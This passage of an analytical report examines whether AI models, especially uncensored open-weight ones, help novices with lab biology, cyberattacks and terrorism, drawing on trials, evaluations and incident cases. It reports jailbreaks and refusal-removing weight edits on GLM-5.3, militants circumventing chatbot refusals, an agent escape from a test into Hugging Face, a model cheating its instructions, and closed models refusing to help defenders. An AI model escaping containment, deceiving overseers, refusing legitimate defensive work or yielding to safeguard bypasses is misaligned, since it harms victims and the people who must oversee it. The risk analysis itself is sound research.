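The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If models made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

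Over half of the internet group managed the cell culture task without a mentor or a model, although specialists had expected it to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Kenney found that militants learned mostly from other people in person, but a video can evidently replace some of what a teacher demonstrates.

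### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no effect"

The numbers behind the main result are too small to show that models don't help people in a laboratory. If two more people with models had finished the core tasks, that group would have been ahead.

"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced the difference, and with so few successes, that is true of almost any plausible difference. Given five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the trial's test. With ten successes, twice as many as the internet group, the headline result would still have been "no significant difference".

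Hong and colleagues' main result is compatible with a success rate in the model group from 0.24 to 2.62 times that of the internet group, so models could have substantially lowered or raised it. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would do so with the internet and 40% with models. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 12% and 27% for the two groups. The core tasks turned out to be much harder for beginners than almost anyone had thought, and 153 people were too few for a task that only nine completed.

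Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks, allowing for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less trust, but other versions gave similar answers.

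People with models also got further before they stopped, and as a group they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the eighth step has also passed the seventh, so a few able people could put their group ahead at many steps in a row.

The trial therefore provides weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one, since a fivefold improvement is well outside the interval. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run the trial, wrote that it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the result and each other's predictions. The forecasters also thought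 that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, so they saw other obstacles besides laboratory skill.

### From the screen to the bench

The studies by Zhang et al. and Active Site used much the same models. The models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks, but may have improved success in the lab by a factor of about 1.4. The most familiar explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge. Someone growing cells has to keep them free of contamination and tell by eye whether they are healthy, and both are hard to learn from text.

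Another explanation is that the participants didn't use the models well. Experts usually write the test questions for AI in precise technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph, though much of the work depends on how things look. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

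If the main problem were that people used the models poorly, those who used them more should have done better, but in cell culture they didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that in internal studies it hasn't published in full, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding is strong evidence of whether using a model more helps, because people choose how much to ask. Diligent people may ask a lot and succeed because they are diligent, while confused people may ask a lot because their work is going wrong.

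Sometimes the models were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task. Its first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, is done at a computer and needs no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 people with models as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made the bench work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several possible pieces, including the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

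That figure may overstate how well most people would do the lab work, because someone careful enough to choose the right DNA is probably also careful with a pipette. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that hands-on skill alone explains the result, since many people went wrong before starting the lab work, often after bad advice from a model. The trial may also be becoming out of date, because bad advice is easier to fix than clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes and gave better answers to badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

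Better advice wouldn't remove every obstacle in the laboratory, however, even for professionals. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with laboratory work.

### A small pilot, and newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial of o1, an older OpenAI model, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had the model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three people with the model and one without it completed the procedure on the first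 attempt. Those who had failed tried again, after which tests confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without.

With only five people in each group, these results are very weak evidence. If the model made no difference, a lead of three to one or larger would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues treated the exercise mainly as a way to learn how to run such trials, and their observations are more useful than the scores. In an early version, participants could show the model their equipment on video, and its replies repeatedly included an instruction to press a red button that didn't exist. This problem seemed to stop with the o1 model, but people complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

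Too many people in the Los Alamos laboratory trial could do the task without AI, and too few in the Active Site laboratory trial could do it at all. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, but this is good advice only if the model makes a very large difference. If the difference is moderate, nearly everyone in both groups will fail, as happened at Active Site. A task that about half the control group can do, such as cell culture, is much better at revealing a moderate effect.

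No public laboratory trial appears to have used models from 2026, but Anthropic has tested one, Claude Mythos Preview, on written work. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario and averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was significant, although no plan was fully workable. The 2024 planning studies had found no clear effect. The tasks and scoring were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the view that newer models help more. The UK AI Security Institute also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, but outsiders can't tell how much the model helped without knowing how many would have succeeded without it.

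Trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. Righetti says Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work. Companies launched four new leading models during that trial. He proposes running a new trial about every six months, testing several models together and checking whether cheaper written tests are still a good guide. He argues that this would work for a model that a company hosts, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Releases that can't be withdrawn, including all open-weight models, would need a different approach.

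### Novices or trained people?

Some critics of Active Site's trial say that it tested the wrong people, because a beginner who can't grow cells is a long way from causing a pandemic even with a model. A trained biologist is much closer, asks better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a model might help them overcome the last obstacle. These critics would learn more from a trial that tested whether a model helps experienced researchers finish a difficult procedure much faster.

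There is a little evidence that models help experts more than beginners. In OpenAI's 2024 study, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them isn't reliable. Active Site's trial found no sign that people with slightly more experience of biology gained more from models in cell culture. However, 84% of its participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the trial can't show how a model would affect a specialist.

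The main reason to test novices is that very few people have advanced training in virology, and a would-be attacker is unlikely to be one of them. If models could bring ordinary people up to that level, there would be far more potential attackers. Experts may also gain less because they have less left to learn, and one who already succeeds nine times out of ten can't double that rate.

Specifying the threat settles much of this dispute. If the concern is someone designing a new pathogen, a team of specialists is the right group to test. Righetti agrees that such trials are needed but expects them to be much harder to run, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. Active Site suggests doctoral students as subjects for future trials. The typical reader of *The Anarchist Cookbook* had no training, so the trials of novices are a better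 guide to what a model adds to a manual like that.

### A comparison without AI

All of these trials compared models with an internet from which the researchers had removed AI. Few people will face that choice in late 2026, because someone without an uncensored model can still ask an ordinary chatbot and will often see an AI summary at the top of their search results. The trials therefore measure what AI adds to the internet, which is more than an uncensored model adds when other AI is already available.

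How much an uncensored model adds beyond an ordinary one depends on how often the ordinary model refuses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, even though the questions were relevant to biological weapons. An uncensored model would have added very little for people like these. But they were answering test questions, and no one asked for help with an attack. Somebody who openly asked for that would meet more refusals. To measure the difference properly, a trial would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one that also had an ordinary model, and one that had the same model with its refusals removed.

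The models in Active Site's trial were also closed, so only their developers can alter them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held, open models had caught up with those in the trial by the spring of 2026, and people can uncensor open models. However, the largest open models need expensive hardware or a paid service. A model small enough for an ordinary laptop may still give a beginner less help than the trial's participants had.

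### Explosives and simple poisons

Every trial described here concerned biology, so the results are only weak evidence of how much a model would help someone with the weapons in the old manuals. Active Site says future trials could cover chemical synthesis. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a task must be safe for beginners even if they make any likely mistake. That rules out real explosives or poisons, so researchers would have to use a harmless substitute.

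Of the tasks tested, cell culture is probably the closest to making a crude weapon, assuming that some crude weapons are easier to make than a virus. Since 55% of people managed it with the internet alone, even a perfect assistant that raised the rate to 100% would have made success only 1.8 times as likely. That is far below a fivefold or tenfold uplift, but a small uplift on a task many people can already do can produce more additional successes than a large uplift on a task almost everyone fails. The models' modest improvement in cell culture, if it was real, meant about 14 more successes for every 100 people, while doubling the share who completed all three core tasks would have meant only about seven more.

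The trial is a poor match for a real attack in other ways too. Active Site provided the laboratory and all the supplies, while an attacker has to obtain materials without attracting attention. The trial didn't test whether a model helps with that. Its participants worked for hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the study, and they weren't allowed to study at home. Breivik said he spent 200 hours on research alone, more than the 156 hours participants had for everything.

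They could also fail as often as they liked, which a bomb-maker can't. Advice that is usually right but occasionally disastrous would therefore help a bomb-maker less than someone growing cells. A trial with harmless chemicals could allow for this by recording the mistakes that would have caused an injury with real materials. If a model made people bolder as well as more skilful, successes and injuries could both increase, and counting only the successes would make the model look more useful to an attacker than it was.

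## Is computer crime a different case?

Readers of *The Anarchist Cookbook* and the beginners in Active Site's laboratory had to carry out instructions by hand. Most computer crime doesn't require that kind of physical work. A language model can write a program that a manual would only describe. If its user connects it to the right software, it can also run the program, read the error message and try again.

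Computer crime weakens several of the obstacles that defeated readers of the old manuals. Tacit physical knowledge matters less because the work doesn't require a steady hand or the ability to tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Failure is less dangerous, since a faulty program usually just stops, while a faulty explosive may injure its maker. And someone who has a working program can copy it for free and use it against many victims.

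Being able to retry also makes errors matter less. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete only about 35% of ten-step camera repairs. If it can tell when a step has failed and has one more independent try, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 90%. So a model that would write a poor manual could still carry out the task fairly well.

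That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is usually true on the attacker's own computer, but on somebody else's network a failed attempt may set off an alarm. The attacker also has to choose a victim, stay unnoticed and turn the break-in into money, which takes the kind of experience Kenney called *métis*.

Removing refusals matters most for computer crimes that take little skill, such as writing a fraudulent email. Breaking into well-made software depends much more on how capable the base model is.

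### What criminal services run on

Zilong Lin and colleagues have twice studied the models behind criminal services. In their earlier study, they examined 212 real cases and identified eight underlying models, some of them uncensored. The services wrote phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), built fake websites and produced code for attacks.

Of the 52 commercial websites in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code and 37 offered sexual role-play. Makers of the models themselves advertised 413 of them, under 4% of the total, for offensive security work and 3,446 for sexual role-play.

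The team also found 229 applications on GitHub that used such models. Two security professionals reviewed them by hand and judged most to be benign. They classed 14 (6%) as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling and none for hacking. That share is far below the 25% that 10a Labs got when a language model did the sorting, which is another reason to be wary of the higher figure.

The researchers found 32 listings related to these models on three underground forums, mostly about sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced users gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals had sold by subscription. This resembles the explosives course that Stenersen followed, except that the newcomers were learning to set up a tool that would do some of the work for them.

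The findings show that criminals are interested in uncensored models and that some services sell access to them, but they don't show as clearly how much the models contribute. Advertisements show only what sellers promise, and buyers of criminal software can't easily complain if it doesn't work. About 71% of the 52 websites also offered ordinary or closed models, so their customers weren't relying on uncensored ones alone. Some of the people who want help with hacking are security testers, not criminals.

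### How well open models attack

Government testers in Britain and the United States gave Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a simulated company network to attack. The network has about 20 machines, and the whole attack takes 32 steps, which would keep a human expert busy for roughly 20 hours. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart.)

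Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best closed models did so in six or seven. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success. But the testers gave the model initial access to the network, which had a deliberate path through it and no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks when directed to and given initial access.

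The two institutes also tested whether models could write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 never took control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open models may be greater than the threat warrants.

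That reassurance lasted only until August 2026, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that it could build complete exploits by itself. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release in April, succeeded in 56.

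A 12% success rate can describe very different models. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, the 50 successes could all come from five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time, and somebody with one particular flaw in mind would almost always fail. If the successes were spread across nearly all the flaws, ten attempts would give that person about a 73% chance of at least one success.

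Other testers' results look quite different in this comparison of exploit-writing scores. The Z.ai figures come from a news story by Baptista and Chen, and the CAISI figures from Vonk.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
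| ExploitBench | Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

Vonk attributes the difference between Anthropic's scores and CAISI's to how they counted, but the choice of comparison also matters. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with one of its own models, announced five months earlier, which made the two look nearly equal. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score and found a wide gap. Both comparisons are fair. Anthropic's shows how soon a dangerous ability reached the public, and CAISI's shows how far ahead the leading companies still were.

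Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its conclusions deserve an independent check. CAISI gave a lower estimate of the model's standing but still called it the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits at more than twice that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

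GLM-5.3's high scores don't make it dependable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that it broke its instructions in separate tests. An attacker may not mind a model that cheats, but one that ignores instructions during a break-in could give its user away.

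### What the refusals were preventing

As released, GLM-5.3 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways around its safeguards in a simulated world, 50 times each. The least effective worked 64% of the time. When they altered the weights to remove refusals, the model complied every time in that scenario, but it still refused 2% to 12% of a broader set of clearly harmful requests. The altered model did no worse on science questions, which fits the evidence that uncensoring leaves a model's abilities largely intact.

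In other tests, the models had little for uncensoring to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks the institutes set. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of earlier open models by Britain's AISI, reports that safeguards barely interfered. OpenAI's gpt-oss hadn't refused hacking tasks either.

A technical exercise that doesn't mention a victim looks much like a security tester's ordinary work, so a model may well accept it while refusing an open request to attack a hospital. Someone who can break an attack into such exercises therefore gains little from an uncensored model, which is more useful to people who don't know how to do that and simply ask for what they want.

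### Why defenders want the same models

Companies hire security testers to attack their systems and report the flaws. A tester may have to show that a flaw is exploitable before the client will pay to fix it, and that can require the same program a criminal would write. A model often can't distinguish a tester from a criminal by the request alone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face defend itself, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open model. This is a good argument for having a capable open model at hand, and for closed models that refuse less during an emergency. It is a weaker argument for uncensored models, because nobody had to uncensor GLM-5.2 for it to do the job.

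Defenders also have reasons to run a model themselves. They may not want to send another company details of a flaw they haven't fixed, and a supplier can change or withdraw a hosted model. The security company Graphistry said that, of the open models it had tested, GLM-5.2 was the first it would recommend for work close to the leading standard, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

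Models have already found flaws in software, which is a more concrete benefit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws it identified in 269 open-source projects.

Companies could compromise by checking who somebody is before giving them a model that doesn't refuse, as in the Anthropic programme. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. This works well for a bank or a large security company. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams need such tools too, and a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get through the vetting. Critics of Z.ai's position reply, according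 to Baptista and Chen, that a developer can hardly enforce safeguards after releasing a model. Leaving hacking material out of a model's training would avoid that problem, but it would also make the model worse for defenders.

### Which side gains more?

Counts of flaws found can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. They show that defenders gain something substantial, but there is no comparable count for attackers, who don't publish lists of the flaws they find. Both sides can also use the same discovery, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it.

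Z.ai's own scores are weak evidence in the defenders' favour. On a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8%, but GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks. An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often fix a flaw without one. However, these scores cover one model at one time, and GLM-5.2 had been considerably worse at writing exploits only two months before.

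Timing may matter more than any one model's strengths. If closed models are ahead and companies restrict the most dangerous ones to defenders, the defenders have some months to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate rests partly on GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched that model with a closed one released four months earlier. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a longer lag, using a different collection of tests.

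Whether that lead is long enough depends on how quickly people install fixes. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a hospital with old equipment may take years, so the defenders' lead helps it very little. Open models could therefore make well-run organisations safer and badly run ones less safe, even if the total number of flaws falls.

Uncensored copies probably favour attackers more than vetted access does, because large defenders have other ways to get a model that doesn't refuse. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. They acknowledged the benefit to defenders but didn't measure one against the other. To do that, researchers could compare how long users take to install fixes with how soon attacks begin, before and after the release of a strong open model. They would still need to separate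 that model's effect from the effects of the other models people were using.

### Saving time is different from replacing skill

The institutes and Anthropic mostly tested what models can do by themselves, so their results don't show whether one of these models would enable an unskilled person to carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't.

Two of Anthropic's sessions come closer, because a person was involved. One researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other session, a smaller version of the model needed 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

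These savings in labour are striking, but Anthropic's security researchers already knew what to ask for and how to recognise success. In the biology tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices with a model often did worse than the model alone. The same could happen here if a beginner points the model at the wrong thing or believes a false report of success. It might happen less often, though, because a model that runs its own code leaves fewer decisions to its user.

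AISI's category of tasks for a "technical non-expert" doesn't fill the gap either. It covers 18 of the 70 tasks in the institute's comparison, which someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve. The label describes how hard the tasks are, and the models did them without such a person's help.

A trial of computer crime with human participants would be much safer than one with explosives, because testers already have simulated networks that beginners can attack without harming anyone. The trial could give one group of novices only the internet, another an ordinary open model, and a third its uncensored version. The comparison would work only if participants had to ask for help with an openly criminal goal.

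The networks would also need working alarms and people monitoring them. A beginner who is caught within an hour of breaking in has achieved much less than one who stays hidden for a month, but a test without defenders would count both as successes.

The least skilled face a further obstacle because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, although people can rent it. The model's refusals are less of an obstacle because modified versions appeared online within days of its release.

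## Have attackers used uncensored models?

In the best-documented violent attacks that involved AI, the attackers used ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT. The public evidence about uncensored models consists mostly of extremists talking about them. Perhaps attackers rarely use these models, or police rarely find out when they do.

### What the incident record counts

Tech Against Terrorism, which built the terrorism benchmark, also keeps a record of real incidents. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in a plot or attack, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The launch announcement, reposted by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, describes them as public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, so the record could include a killer with no political aim.

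The figure of 70 includes everyone who died in these attacks, whether or not AI made a difference. If a gunman asks a chatbot when a shopping centre opens and then kills ten people there, the total could rise by ten, even though he could have found the opening hours elsewhere in seconds. News reports that "linked" attacks to *The Anarchist Cookbook* had the same weakness.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) reports an increase in cases, but the increase is also hard to interpret because everyone else was using AI more too. If half the young men in a country use chatbots, about half of its young male attackers probably will as well, even if the chatbots don't help them. The headline figures also don't separate uncensored models from ordinary ones, so the individual cases are more informative.

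### What individual attackers used

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. According to Black Eagle Group (2026), Sheriff Kevin McMahill called his use of ChatGPT a "game changer" and said it was the first known case in the United States of AI helping someone plan such a device.

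OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. OpenAI was defending its own product, but its point about availability, which is also made about the Cookbook, is fairly persuasive in this case. Livelsberger had spent years in the Special Forces, whose manuals were the source of most of William Powell's material, and nothing the police published shows that he needed a chatbot.

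On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four others. According to federal court papers, he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. Officials didn't publicly name the application, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it was uncensored. According to the same papers, another man, Daniel Park, supplied materials and stayed with Bartkus for about two weeks while they experimented. Park died in custody before a trial could test the allegations. If they are true, Bartkus also had Park's help, which makes it difficult to say what the chatbot contributed.

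ChatGPT also appears in two other attacks from 2025. A 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, had used it to help write a manifesto, according to the German broadcaster DW. That may have helped him explain himself, but it didn't make him more capable of carrying out the stabbing.

The other case is a bombing in Delhi in November. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main defendant, who had links to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites their charge sheet. This is the clearest of the four claims that a chatbot taught an attacker something technical, but the charge sheet is an accusation, and it doesn't separate what he learned from each source. The beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful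 than any single AI model.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from north-east Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, reports on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and early 2026 and cover events from 2023 to about the middle of 2025.

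According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both factions used AI to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Each faction then set up a unit to manage the accounts and subscriptions, put commanders' questions to the chatbots and pass the answers back. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves.

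The online explosives course that Stenersen studied ended when its instructor disappeared. Boko Haram's trainers also left, but they offered follow-up help, and the chatbots were still available.

HSToday names only mainstream tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. These sometimes refused requests, and companies sometimes suspended accounts, but the former members called these problems manageable. Trained users found ways around refusals or tried another company's chatbot. An uncensored model would have saved them some trouble, but it would probably make more difference to a beginner working alone, with no trainer or spare accounts.

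Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members remembered bigger explosions and better-coordinated attacks, but the group was also gaining experience and getting help from abroad. Only some members had access to the AI, so some of the 27 may have been repeating what others told them.

One commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But in the podcast discussion *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), she said that the group also received false answers. Some people died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following a chatbot's instructions. She couldn't tell whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly. It is similarly unclear whether the instructions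 or the readers were at fault in the Justice Department's stories of people injured using printed manuals.

In the strongest claim from the interviews, members of the faction aligned with Islamic State said that AI finally gave them the specific answers they needed on armed drones, after they had experimented for a long time, searched the internet and received foreign help. If so, AI made a real difference to that faction, even though armed drones already existed elsewhere. The claim rests on their word, and after working on the problem for so long, they may be giving too much credit to the last thing they tried.

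AI companies responded to the study by saying their safeguards had improved since the period it covers. Juelich welcomed this but pointed out that people still get around the latest safeguards. She also argued that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable open-weight models are freely available. By that reasoning, better safeguards on closed chatbots could push groups like Boko Haram towards uncensored models.

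In the same discussion, Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar at American University, called the change largely incremental, with improvements of perhaps 5% or 10% in some activities. Those figures are her impression, not measurements. In Somalia, she found that the government was gaining more from AI than its enemy, al-Shabaab. AI cameras in the capital had made car bombings harder, and American air strikes had made the group wary of phones and the internet. Such a group would have good reason to want a model that works offline, but Bacon didn't report that al-Shabaab had one.

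### What extremists say about uncensored models

An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Islamic State has circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" among its supporters. This shows official interest in AI but not specifically in uncensored models, where the evidence of interest is weaker.

The most specific example comes from *Extremist Content Online*, a report by the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists. In January 2026 its researchers found a user in a pro-Islamic State chatroom who had posted what he said was a conversation with a service called Uncensored AI about destroying Trump Tower. He claimed that the paid version would give instructions for making any explosive. The researchers asked the free version for such instructions but couldn't get them.

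That test doesn't show whether the paid version would have answered. Nobody has confirmed that the conversation was genuine or that the service ran on a model with altered weights. When NPR mentioned the claim four months later, it made clear that this was only the user's account, but it left out the researchers' failed test.

*Nebezpečí abliterované AI*, a post on the Czech blog Pepik Hipik (2026), claims that terrorist groups tell their followers to run AI on their own computers to avoid surveillance. The post is an AI-assisted summary of an article about abliterated models. It names no group and quotes no document, so the claim remains unverified. Even if the claim is true, it may not be about uncensored models, because an ordinary open model on a laptop is just as private.

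Interest among criminals is better documented. NPR reported that when someone on a cybercrime forum wanted help with scam calls, another user recommended Weidmann's tool for removing refusals.

### Efficiency or transformation?

Three security researchers at Coventry University, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, argued in May 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform terrorism. They considered what AI lets terrorists do, how easily terrorists can get it, and what effect it has. They concluded that AI clearly speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but that there is much less evidence of automated radicalisation or new methods of attack.

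They also argued that terrorists have usually preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and close at hand. Attackers were using knives and vehicles while politicians warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberweapons. A CSIS figure supports this view, as guns and a few types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. CSIS expects AI to modestly increase the competence of less skilled attackers.

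Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. If terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, he argues, they should like a powerful uncensored model on private hardware. It requires no account, no company can see what they ask, and nobody can withdraw it.

No single model yet has all these qualities, which weakens Hadley's reply. A small uncensored model is cheap and private, but it contains much less knowledge than a very large one. Hadley acknowledges that the largest open models are beyond an individual's means, and suggests that someone could offer an uncensored one as an online service. Companies such as Abliteration already sell access to large uncensored models, but their customers lose the privacy that makes a small model attractive.

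Attackers can also use ordinary chatbots, which are even easier to use than uncensored models. Boko Haram had money, laptops and foreign trainers, but its former members named the same tools that everyone else uses. That is what one would expect from Glazzard and colleagues' argument. This pattern may change if ordinary chatbots get better at refusing or small models get much better at answering, and both could happen quickly.

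The Boko Haram study, which came out after Glazzard and colleagues' article, counts against their view that terrorists have taken up AI only in limited, low-stakes ways. They cited an unpublished observation by Thomas Hegghammer, a historian of jihadism, that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. They also noted that only 13% of people in Chad had internet access in 2025, but Boko Haram, which has fought on both sides of the border with Chad, needed only a few connected laptops and people trained to use them.

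Part of the disagreement is about which users matter. Hadley worries most about individuals who radicalise themselves, often young people. Glazzard and colleagues ask whether AI changes what terrorists as a whole can do. AI could make thousands of isolated people slightly more dangerous without transforming terrorism.

### Is encouragement worse than information?

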